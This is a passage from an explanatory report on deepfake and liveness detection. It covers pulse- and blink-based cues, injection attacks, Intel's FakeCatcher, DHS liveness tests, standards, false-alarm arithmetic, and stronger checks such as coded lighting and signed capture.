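Five years passed before Speth and colleagues made a mask appear to have a pulse by shining light on it. Chen and colleagues added pulses to mask videos a year later. Both were laboratory experiments. The gap may be due more to how few people tried than to how hard it was.

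### Deepfakes that blink

In June 2018, Li, Chang and Lyu posted *In Ictu Oculi*, which proposed blinking as a way to detect deepfakes. Published photographs rarely show people with their eyes closed, so networks trained on them had few examples of closed eyes, and their fakes hardly blinked. The detector was a network that classified an eye as open or closed in each frame, taking earlier frames into account.

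A person at rest blinks about 17 times a minute. If blinks came at random moments, a real ten-second clip would contain none about 6% of the time, and a real thirty-second clip would almost always contain at least one. The absence of blinking was therefore a good clue that a longer video was fake.

The blinking flaw did not last. Scoles (2018), in Wired's *These New Tricks Can Outsmart Deepfake Videos*, reported that a few weeks after the researchers put their draft online, they received anonymous emails linking to deepfakes that blinked more normally. Fixing the flaw needed no new kind of generator, since training images with closed eyes were easy to find.

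This account comes from the detector's developers and covers a handful of videos, so it does not show how quickly most deepfakes began to blink normally. Some deepfake makers may also have been working on blinking already, because viewers notice a face that never blinks.

Viewers do not notice a missing pulse, so deepfake makers did not need to add one to fool them. An early report on heartbeat detection by HSToday, a homeland security news site, still listed unnatural eyelid movement among the usual signs of a deepfake. It presented the pulse as promising because nobody knew of a generator that could mimic blood flow. Gizmodo Australia was more sceptical and predicted that developers would respond to FakeCatcher by adding the colour changes caused by blood flow to their fakes. Researchers have since shown that this is possible.

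### Video that bypasses the camera

Photos, screens and masks must be shown to the camera, so a liveness check can look for signs such as light reflecting off a screen or the edge of a mask. An injection attack replaces the camera's stream, so these signs are absent.

Criminals were using injection by 2018, according to a case the South China Morning Post reported in March 2021. Prosecutors in Shanghai said two men had bought photographs of strangers, animated them to blink and nod, and fed the videos to a government face-recognition system. The blink prompt, designed to stop printed photos, did not stop these videos. The men used the identities to issue false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million).

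Li, Wang and colleagues tested commercial services more systematically in *Seeing is Living?* (USENIX Security 2022), submitting deepfakes to the liveness services that leading cloud companies sell to app developers. Most of the services had no deepfake detection. Some of the others caught high-quality fakes but missed low-quality ones, so how convincing a fake looked to a person did not reliably predict whether it would pass. Apps that used the services were also vulnerable, and the vendors confirmed the findings.

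The results are four years old and do not describe today's products. They are still a useful example of how defenders lagged, because face-swapping programs had been freely available since about the beginning of 2018.

### Intel's FakeCatcher

Intel made the best-known attempt to sell pulse-based detection. In November 2022, it announced that it had turned FakeCatcher into a product that was 96% accurate and returned results in milliseconds. The milliseconds can only refer to computing time, because measuring a pulse requires at least a second or two of video. Intel suggested social networks, news organizations and nonprofits as users, so the product was meant more for judging published videos than for identity checks.

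The announcement does not name the test behind the 96% accuracy figure. Ciftci and colleagues had reported the same accuracy on FaceForensics in 2019, but a lower one on Celeb-DF, a harder dataset.

The BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos* describes a small outside test of FakeCatcher in 2023, using about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The fakes came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and most changed only the mouth and voice. FakeCatcher caught all but one of the fakes. It also labelled several real clips as fake, and the BBC explained that pixelation makes blood flow harder to detect.

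In a lip-synced fake, the cheeks and forehead are still real footage and keep whatever pulse the original video had. A detector that looked only for a missing heartbeat should have missed many of these clips. Intel's FakeCatcher also analyses eye movement, but the eyes in such a fake are real too. FakeCatcher may have picked up traces of processing, or it may have labelled most of the clips fake, in which case catching nearly all the fakes would not show that it can tell fake from real. The BBC did not publish enough figures to determine which.

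Ilke Demir, who designed FakeCatcher with Ciftci, told the BBC that a warning that a video may be fake carries a different weight from a firm verdict. Intel also cited 91% accuracy in a test on 140 fake videos "in the wild" and their real counterparts. The test set looks very much like the collection of 142 online videos on which Ciftci and colleagues had reported 91.07% accuracy four years earlier. Matt Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, did not dispute Intel's numbers but doubted that they applied to real conditions. He wanted independent researchers to examine the system.

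No such examination seems to have appeared. Intel still presents FakeCatcher as a demonstration on its *Trusted Media* page and doesn't appear to have announced that the project has ended. Demir has left Intel and now runs the start-up Cauth AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Speaker Bio*. Williams (2025), in *Norton rolls out AI deepfake scam protection for Intel PCs*, reported that deepfake protection for consumers arrived on Intel's newest PCs in September 2025 as part of a Norton product.

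### Government tests of commercial checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most informative public tests of liveness checks, at a laboratory in Maryland. The tests use only presentation attacks. Vendors enter either active systems, which ask the user to perform an action such as turning their head, or passive ones, which analyse the images without asking the user to do anything.

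*Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, summarizes an early round of the assessment with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The worst system missed 88% of the printed photos and screen replays, the cheapest attacks, while the median system missed 2%. Active systems often rejected real users, with an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those over 45.

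In 2025, DHS tested 18 systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), and the results came out in March 2026. According to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, the test involved 645 volunteers, several types of smartphone and three classes of attack. Class A covers printouts and screen replays, class B covers masks and cut-out photos, and class C covers attacks that need special hardware or more money.

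Most systems did well on one kind of error and badly on the other. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive systems rejected few enough real users to meet the DHS limit, but only one of the 12 missed few enough attacks. Three of the six active systems met the limit for missed attacks. The three vendors with the best results have identified themselves:

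| Vendor | Type | Attacks missed | Real users rejected | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |

DHS allowed systems to turn away at most 5% of real users. Identy.io stopped every attack but narrowly exceeded that limit, so it failed overall. Only Idemia and Paravision met all the limits.

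These tests do not measure how well pulse detection works. The vendors have not said which cues their systems use, and a system that needs only 2.3 seconds has time for about three heartbeats, too few for a steady pulse reading. The results also do not show how well the systems detect deepfakes sent by injection.

DHS is now extending the programme to deepfakes. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported the change in September 2026, when applications for the new round, RIVR-2, were only just opening, according to a notice listed by Newsroom America. In October, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) described the round's benchmarks and tougher datasets. The benchmarks are targets that systems will have to meet, so the scores from the 2025 rally are still the programme's latest measurements. DHS plans to name the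 vendors in its results from the third round.

### What the standards cover

ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard first published in 2017, sets out how to test a system against presentation attacks and report the results. A laboratory shows the system many examples of each type of fake, such as a particular kind of mask, and records how often the system accepts them. It reports this error rate separately for each type, so good results against photos can't hide a weakness against masks. It also reports how often the system rejects real people.

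The standard does not set a pass mark. Testing laboratories and buyers decide which attacks to include and how many errors to allow, and the laboratories also created the numbered levels that vendors advertise. A certificate therefore describes how one version of a product handled a chosen set of fakes. It doesn't cover an attacker who keeps adjusting a fake until it passes. Injected video is outside the standard because it is never shown to the camera.

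A European specification from 2024, CEN/TS 18099, fills part of this gap. It covers both the false video and the route by which it enters the system. A product can do well by securing the route, for example by verifying that the video comes from the phone's own camera, even if it recognizes deepfakes poorly. Securing the route does not depend on how realistic the fake is, so a more realistic pulse would not help the attacker.

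Few vendors have passed such a test. Idemia blocked every attack in an evaluation by the laboratory BixeLab. In October, Burt (2026) wrote in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that the company had joined the "exclusive ranks" of face-biometrics companies with confirmed compliance.

A perfect score can also rest on few attempts. A test summary from the vendor FaceTec (2025) lists 48 injection attacks in one evaluation, all rejected. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of possible attacks, a true failure rate of up to about 6% would still be consistent with that result. They were not a random sample, and criminals will look for the attacks the laboratory left out.

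Methods for testing deepfake detection are less developed. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still recruiting a researcher to work out how to measure real-time deepfake detection and injection prevention (Michigan Tech, *PREP0003810 Research Associate*, 2026).

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 videos, of which 1 in 1,000 is fake, with a detector that catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos. It catches 99 of the 100 fakes but also flags 999 of the 99,900 real videos, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are correct.

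The next table repeats the calculation with error rates measured for real systems. The RIVR figures come from presentation attacks and the others from deepfake datasets, so the table shows the effect of false alarms but does not rank the systems.

| System | Fakes caught | Real ones flagged | Alarms that are right, 1 fake in 1,000 | Alarms that are right, 1 fake in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 99% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
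| Paravision in RIVR | 98.3% | 0.5% | 16% | 67% |
| Idemia in RIVR | 96.7% | 4.8% | 2% | 17% |
| FakeCatcher on Celeb-DF | 99.4% | 23.6% | 0.4% | 4% |
| PulseGuard, equal-error threshold | 75% | 25% | 0.3% | 3% |

Catching more fakes hardly changes these results. Even if the detector in the example caught every fake, only 9% of its alarms would be right. Reducing its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%. False alarms are a serious problem for pulse-based detectors because compression and movement can hide a real person's pulse, and a change of video source alone made some classifiers flag nearly all real videos.

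The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If the check rejects a bank customer, they can usually try again or speak to an employee, but a politician whose genuine speech is labeled "fake" on a social network may have no quick remedy. The proportion of fakes also varies. If a journalist has other reasons to think a video is as likely fake as real, an alarm from the detector in the example would be right 99% of the time.

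### How much weight the record can bear

This history is observational. No one has assigned a pulse check to some companies and not others, then compared their fraud losses. Better checks may have pushed attackers from masks and screens to injected video, but generators and injection tools were also getting cheaper. The time between a cue's introduction and the first reported way around it also depends on how many people were trying to beat it and whether they told anyone.

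Vendors supply much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Idemia announced its score from the earlier round before DHS had released the results, as Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* shows. After the 2025 rally, Paravision advertised that it had beaten the best active system on security, meaning Idemia's, but Identy.io's active system had missed no attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, only three liveness vendors had by then been willing to reveal that they took part.

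Aware, which also identified itself, reported that its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B and that its passive system blocked every attack in class C. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* repeats these claims. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation*, a 2026 press release, states that no other system stopped every attack. If so, Aware's active system missed some of the expensive attacks in class C, and its passive system missed some of the cheap ones in class A or B.

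Failures in actual use are harder to count, because a fake that passes looks like an ordinary customer, and a company that discovers it later has little reason to publicize it. Fortune's *Ex-Google click fraud czar emerges from stealth with an on-device AI shield* (2026) reports that the FBI recorded more than 22,000 complaints of AI-related crime in 2025, the first year it counted them separately. That total does not separate out the cases that involved a face video, let alone a liveness check. Security researchers bias the record in the other direction, because they usually announce when they break a system but rarely when they fail to.

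A cue can still be useful after someone has found a way around it. A blink check still stops a person holding up an ordinary photograph, and the system that missed 88% of printouts and screen replays in the DHS test would have benefited from any cue that worked against them. A pulse check could likewise stop an unlit mask or a talking face with no pulse, if it really measures a pulse. It would lose most of that value if a popular deepfake program began adding a pulse automatically, because the attack would then require no extra effort from its users.

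No publicly documented fraud appears to have involved a deliberately faked pulse. Some frauds may well have used video that carried over the pulse of the real person behind the fake face, as Seibold and colleagues found in real-time face swaps, but the fraudsters would not have known or cared. Many deepfake frauds face no automated check at all. In the best-known case, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million in early 2024 after a video meeting with fake colleagues, who only had to convince the employee.

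The lack of known cases is weak evidence that pulse checks are hard to beat. Criminals have little reason to fake a heartbeat unless they face a check that measures one, and vendors seldom disclose whether their checks do.

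## Tests of stronger checks: local blood flow, challenges and signed recordings

Adding one pulse waveform to a whole face is fairly easy, so researchers have looked for checks that are harder to fool. Some measure blood flow in separate parts of the face. Others require the person on camera to respond to an unpredictable challenge, or mark genuine footage as it is recorded. Most published tests of these checks used ordinary fakes, so we need to consider separately what an adaptive attacker would have to do.

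### Maps of local blood flow

After finding heartbeats in face swaps, Seibold and colleagues recommended in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* that detectors examine how the pulse spreads across the face. Blood reaches different parts of the skin at different times. At 72 beats per minute, a beat lasts 833 milliseconds. If the pulse reaches the forehead 20 milliseconds after the cheek (an invented figure), the forehead's wave lags by 20/833 of a cycle, or about 9 degrees. The delay is shorter than the 40 milliseconds between frames at 25 frames per second, but a program can still measure it by fitting a wave to hundreds of frames. The delays and pulse strengths of many small patches of skin form a map.

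Seibold and colleagues describe their classifier's AUC of 0.874 on maps of local blood flow as preliminary, and they report no scores for compressed video or for face-swapping programs it was not trained on. A reviewer can judge by eye whether a map is plausible, but the classifier's output does not show why it labelled a map real or fake.

Local maps also need much better video than a single heart rate does. In the earlier example, the average of 10,000 skin pixels had noise of 0.02 brightness levels, and the pulse was 0.3 levels. Dividing those pixels into 100 patches leaves 100 pixels in each and raises the noise in each patch's average to 0.2 levels, so the pulse is only 1.5 times as large as the noise instead of 15 times. The studio camera recorded about five million pixels per frame, several times as many as a typical webcam.

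Seibold and colleagues themselves warn that attackers may try to mimic blood-flow patterns. The attacker would need a plausible map, but not one that matches the person shown, because the detector has no record of that person's circulation. The maker of a face swap could copy the pattern from the driver video. Makers of other fakes could vary the shape of the pulse between parts of the face, as the *Heartian* avatar already does. Zhou and colleagues' training loss compares one waveform with a target. An attacker could make the same comparison for every patch of the face, which would take more work than adding a single pulse but would use a similar method.

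### Pulse and behaviour together

Yang and colleagues looked for mismatches between the pulse and the movements of the face. Their detector processes 160 frames at a time, or five to eight seconds of video. For each frame, it receives 96 numbers from PhysFormer, the pulse-measuring network, and 26 from a program that tracks head position, gaze and facial muscle movements. An attention mechanism combines the pulse numbers at each moment with the movement numbers at every moment, and vice versa. A small network then uses the result to classify the clip.

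The researchers split the people in their recordings into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four. No person or driver video appeared in both training and testing. The real and fake videos also had the same resolution and frame rate, which removes one of the shortcuts that helped earlier detectors.

| Features used | AUC on face swaps | AUC on motion transfers |
|---|---|---|
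| Behaviour only | 0.512 | 0.930 |
| Pulse only | 0.893 | 0.953 |
| Both, placed side by side | 0.902 | 0.955 |
| Both, linked by attention | 0.928 | 0.968 |

On face swaps, the combined detector's AUC was 0.035 higher than that of the pulse features alone. Its AUC had a standard deviation of 0.057 across the five groups, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

The scores on motion transfers are harder to interpret. Most people in the real videos sit fairly still, whereas Yang and colleagues chose driver videos with varied head and face motion for the fakes. A detector could score well by treating lively movement as a sign of forgery, but it would wrongly flag many people in ordinary video calls.

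It is also unclear whether the detector uses the relationship between pulse and behaviour. A simple test would combine the pulse features of one real recording with the behaviour features of another. If the detector accepted the mixture as readily as an intact recording, it would have to be relying on something else. The study does not include this test or any tests on the background or unfamiliar generators.

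Yang and colleagues used Celeb-DF to retrain the part of the detector that combines the features, and the detector's AUC on that collection was 0.861. Its accuracy was 91.2%, but labelling every video in the collection fake would be about as accurate.

An adaptive attacker would have to produce a natural pulse, natural behaviour and a natural relation between the two. A face swap makes this easier because the pulse and behaviour come from the same real person in the driver video, so the attacker only has to make the swapping network preserve them more faithfully. Someone making a talking face from a photograph would have to generate all three.

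### How a particular person talks

A checker with genuine footage of the person supposedly shown in a video can ask the narrower question of whether that person normally moves like that. *ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) describes a detector built for this purpose using 445 hours of real video and no fakes.

The program describes the face in each frame by 53 numbers, 50 for expression and three for the jaw. During training, it adds random noise to these numbers, and a network learns to work out what the noise was, with the soundtrack as a clue. The researchers then add a small component for one person and train it on real videos of that person, which takes about 15 minutes for eight videos. To check a new video, the program adds noise again and measures the network's error twice:

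score = error with the personal component / error without it

If the person moves as usual, the personal component helps and the score is low. For example, errors of 0.18 and 0.20 give a score of 0.90, while errors of 0.21 and 0.20 give 1.05. Dividing the errors is necessary because some speech is harder to predict, whoever is talking.

The average AUC was 0.952 on four older datasets. Severe compression lowered the AUC by only 0.02, compared with 0.37 for another detector, AltFreezing. Shiohara and colleagues also made 36 clips of three well-known people with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and measured an average AUC of 0.944, with scores of 1.000, 0.986 and 0.847 for the three people. Each score is based on 12 real and 12 fake clips, and the real ones were cut from only four longer videos, so the average could easily change with more people.

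The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' press release, *Researchers develop new method for detecting manipulated videos*, overstates these figures. It reports accuracy above 95% on older datasets and says the method correctly identified almost 95% of the Sora 2 fakes, but both figures are AUCs. On KoDF, where the AUC was 0.953, accuracy was between 86% and 91%, depending on the threshold. The press release also describes earlier detectors as barely better than a coin toss on Sora 2, but ID-Reveal, an older method that also uses reference videos, reached an AUC of 0.810.

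Shiohara and colleagues tested their detector on blurred, noisy and compressed videos, but not on fakes optimized against it. To fool the detector, a generator would have to learn the target's habits of expression, which is harder than learning a pulse that only has to be plausible for some human. But an attacker can train a generator on the same public videos that the defender uses. The attacker could also add the detector's score to the generator's loss.

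Without the soundtrack, the detector's average AUC fell only from 0.952 to 0.937, so it relies mostly on how the face moves and much less on whether the movement fits the words. Processing eight seconds of video takes about 46 seconds on a data-centre processor, and the method needs about a minute of genuine footage of the person. It is therefore much better suited to checking a disputed clip of a politician than to verifying a new bank customer's identity.

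### Why a person's own pulse is not a secret

A checker with reference recordings of a person could also test whether the heartbeat in a video matches theirs. The shape of the pulse wave differs between people, and researchers have built login systems that recognize a user by it, normally with a sensor on the wrist or finger. In *Hiding Your Signals*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could steal this waveform from a video of the user's face.

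The study used recordings of 56 people who wore a wristband sensor while a camera filmed them. For each person, the researchers trained a system to recognize single heartbeats from the wristband. They then extracted a pulse from the video, averaged it over many beats and presented it to the system. The system accepted these video signals about 35% of the time, compared with about 15% for signals from other people. The rate ranged from 98% for one person to zero for some others, whose face and wrist signals had different shapes.

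A system that accepts 15% of strangers is weak even without an attack. The stolen signals also came from unusually good video, recorded at 227 megabits per second, and Li and colleagues found the video in four other collections too poor for this attack. A compressed clip on social media may therefore reveal much less. But better extractors may recover more from old videos, and people can't change a stolen heartbeat as they would a password.

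The same study tested security protocols for body sensors that turn the time between heartbeats into a key. About 60% of the bits inferred from video were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers describe this as a 60% chance of breaking the protocol, which is wrong for any key longer than one bit. The chance of getting 128 independent bits right would be 0.6¹²⁸, or about 4 in 10²⁹. Protocols that tolerate some wrong bits would be easier to break.

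To protect users, Li and colleagues added an artificial wave to the skin in the video before publication. In 13 especially vulnerable videos, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 6%. But such a privacy filter gives a genuine video a false pulse, so a detector that looks for edited pulses, such as Lin and colleagues', might flag real people who only wanted to keep their health data private.

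### Challenges during a call

The real person behind a live face swap can nod or turn when asked, so a challenge tests how well the swapping program reproduces the response. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) paired requests for random gestures with an existing deepfake detector in 108 live sessions with real and swapped faces. Head turns and combined gestures improved detection most. Facial expressions gave no clear gain, which is unsurprising because copying expressions is a swapping program's main task. With one of the swapping programs, asking people to cover part of the face made detection worse than letting them sit still.

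How much each gesture helps depends on what current programs do badly. Head turns will probably help less if developers train on more footage of turned heads.

Some challenges use light and do not require the caller to do anything. In 2022, Gerstner and Farid proposed changing the colour of the caller's screen and checking whether the light on the face changes with it. Guo, Wang and Lyu object in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) that room light and make-up can disturb this measurement. They instead display a simple shape on the screen and look for its reflection in the caller's eyes.

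In tests with two people, the program could match the shape in real eyes, but the correlation with the shape was nearly zero in the eyes of live deepfakes. Changing the room light had little effect. However, the callers sat only about 30 centimetres from the screen. At that distance, the study's formula gives a reflection of about 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 720 pixels high. At 60 centimetres, a more usual distance for a laptop, it gives about 4 by 4, which is too small to recognize most shapes.

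The generators in this test were not optimized to reproduce reflections. An adaptive attacker would have to add the shape shown on the screen to both eyes, with the right size and position, as the head moves. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the check could predict a fixed shape, so they recommend random or more complex ones. These would force the attacker to react live, but the attacker could still see which shape to add because the check displays it.

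The defender can then measure the delay. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) combines random gaze targets with random changes in light. Eyes take a certain time to respond to each, and a deepfake program adds its own processing time. The protocol's penalty grows with the square of this extra delay, so an attacker who cuts the delay from 200 to 50 milliseconds reduces the penalty to a sixteenth. Faster hardware weakens the check every year, and a slow internet connection can make an honest user's response look late.

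*Shaking the Fake* (2024) uses movement instead of light. The check makes the caller's phone vibrate, which blurs the camera picture, and then looks for matching blur in the face. This catches a generator that draws a sharp face in a shaking picture. However, a live swap receives the blurred camera frames as input, so a generator could learn to copy the blur, much as it already copies lighting.

### Light that carries a code

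An event organizer cannot control every camera in the room, but can control the lamps. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, make a lamp's brightness vary very slightly according to a secret random code. Every camera in the room records the variation. An analyst who knows the code can later calculate how strongly each pixel follows it:

r = sum of c(t) × y(t) / sum of c(t)²

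Here c(t) is the change in the lamp at time t, y(t) is the brightness of the pixel, and r is how much of the lamp's light the pixel shows. If the code is +1, −1, +1, −1, a pixel with brightness values of 100.5, 99.5, 100.5 and 99.5 gives r = 2/4 = 0.5. A pasted object with a steady brightness of 100 gives r = 0. Calculating r for every pixel produces a second image of the scene, lit only by the coded lamp, in which pasted objects are black.

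The code also covertly timestamps the footage. In a staged interview, Michael and colleagues used it to show that an answer had been moved from an earlier sound check to follow a different question. They tested the method in nine real scenes, including a public event where more than 100 people did not notice the lamp. The quantitative tests mostly measure how clearly the analyst can recover the code, so they provide no AUC to compare with other detectors.

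Movement, dark surfaces and overexposed areas make the result less certain. In direct sunlight, the code was too weak to line up with the video as a whole, though the researchers recovered it from shaded areas. The code occupies 2 to 9 Hz, which overlaps the pulse band, so a coded lamp might also interfere with a pulse-based detector. CHROM and POS should cancel most of this interference.

Unlike most of the other studies, this one considers attackers who know about the defence. Several basic attempts to estimate the code and add it to a fake left visible traces, because small errors in the estimate leave parts of the original scene behind. Even an attacker who steals the code must produce two consistent pictures, the ordinary view and the view under the coded lamp alone. Darkening a shirt by multiplying its pixels by a constant is hard to detect, because the code shrinks in the same proportion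 and the result looks like a shirt that really was darker.

Face swaps may also be a difficult case, because they might carry over the code from the driver video just as they can carry over a heartbeat. Michael and colleagues include a deepfake among their examples, but finding out how often this happens would require tests with many swapping programs.

*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) hides the mark in the colour of the light, varying the mixture of wavelengths from LED lamps so that a camera records the changes but people see steady white light. In either version, somebody has to install the lamps before the event and keep the code secret afterwards.

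### Infrared and thermal cameras

Near-infrared and thermal cameras give the checker a second view of the same face, which is mainly useful against presentation attacks. Ordinary screens emit very little near-infrared light, so a fake shown on one looks dark to a near-infrared camera. Thermal cameras record the heat that a face gives off, which a printed photo lacks and a mask alters. Near-infrared light is less suitable than green light for measuring a pulse because blood absorbs much less of it.

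In an injection attack, the forger would have to replace both video streams and keep them consistent. Generators have far less infrared or thermal footage to train on than ordinary video, but such footage is not inherently impossible to imitate. Companies can also require this check only of customers who have an infrared or thermal camera.

### Signing a recording

Cryptographic signing lets people check whether a file has changed since it was signed, regardless of how real a face looks. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera that follows the standard calculates a short digital fingerprint of each file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel, the file no longer matches the signed fingerprint.

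A better generator does not help an attacker forge such a signature. The attacker has to steal a key or get a genuine device to sign false material. In September 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates. Feeding video into a device before the signing step can exploit the same weakness, and pointing a signing camera at a good screen requires no technical break-in. The signature is valid in each case because signing authenticates the file without checking whether the scene was real.

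*NOWA* (2025) adds the mark earlier, in the camera's optics. A patterned mask in the aperture alters the incoming light in a characteristic way, and a program later looks for areas where this mark is missing. Video injected behind the lens would lack the mark unless the attacker could simulate it, but video played on a screen in front of the lens would still receive it.

Signing fails most often because genuine footage has no signature. Most cameras in use do not sign, and many websites remove the information when they process an upload. If 5% of genuine videos carried a signature, a platform that treated unsigned videos as fake would wrongly flag the other 95%. Michael and colleagues also point out that a simple checksum shows that a file has changed but cannot distinguish harmless compression from an inserted object. To address this, C2PA lets editing programs and websites add their own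 signed records, which works only if all of them take part.

### What an attacker can prepare

The table compares what a forger would need for each check and whether the forger can practise beforehand.

| Check | What the attacker must produce | Known in advance? | Works on existing video? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local blood flow | Plausible pulse timing and strength across the face | Yes | Yes, if the quality is high |
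| Pulse and behaviour | Both, with a natural relation between them | Yes | Yes |
| A person's way of talking | The target's habits of expression | Yes, from public video | Yes, with reference footage |
| A person's own pulse | The target's pulse waveform | Sometimes, from good video | Yes, with a reference and good quality |
| Random gestures | A live fake that survives the movement | The types, but not the choice | No |
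| Screen light and eye reflections | The right reflection or response, with little delay | No, if random | No |
| Coded room light | A scene consistent with a secret code | No, unless the code leaks | Only if the lamps were coded |
| Infrared or thermal camera | A matching second video | Yes | Only if such a camera was recording |
| Signed capture | A valid signature on false video | The format, but not the key | Only if the camera signed it |

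Every check that withholds something from the attacker needs help at the time of recording from the call software, the owner of the room or the maker of the camera. A journalist who receives an anonymous clip usually has none of this help and has to rely on blood flow, behaviour or other traces in the picture. The forger may have had months to practise against detectors that measure these traces.
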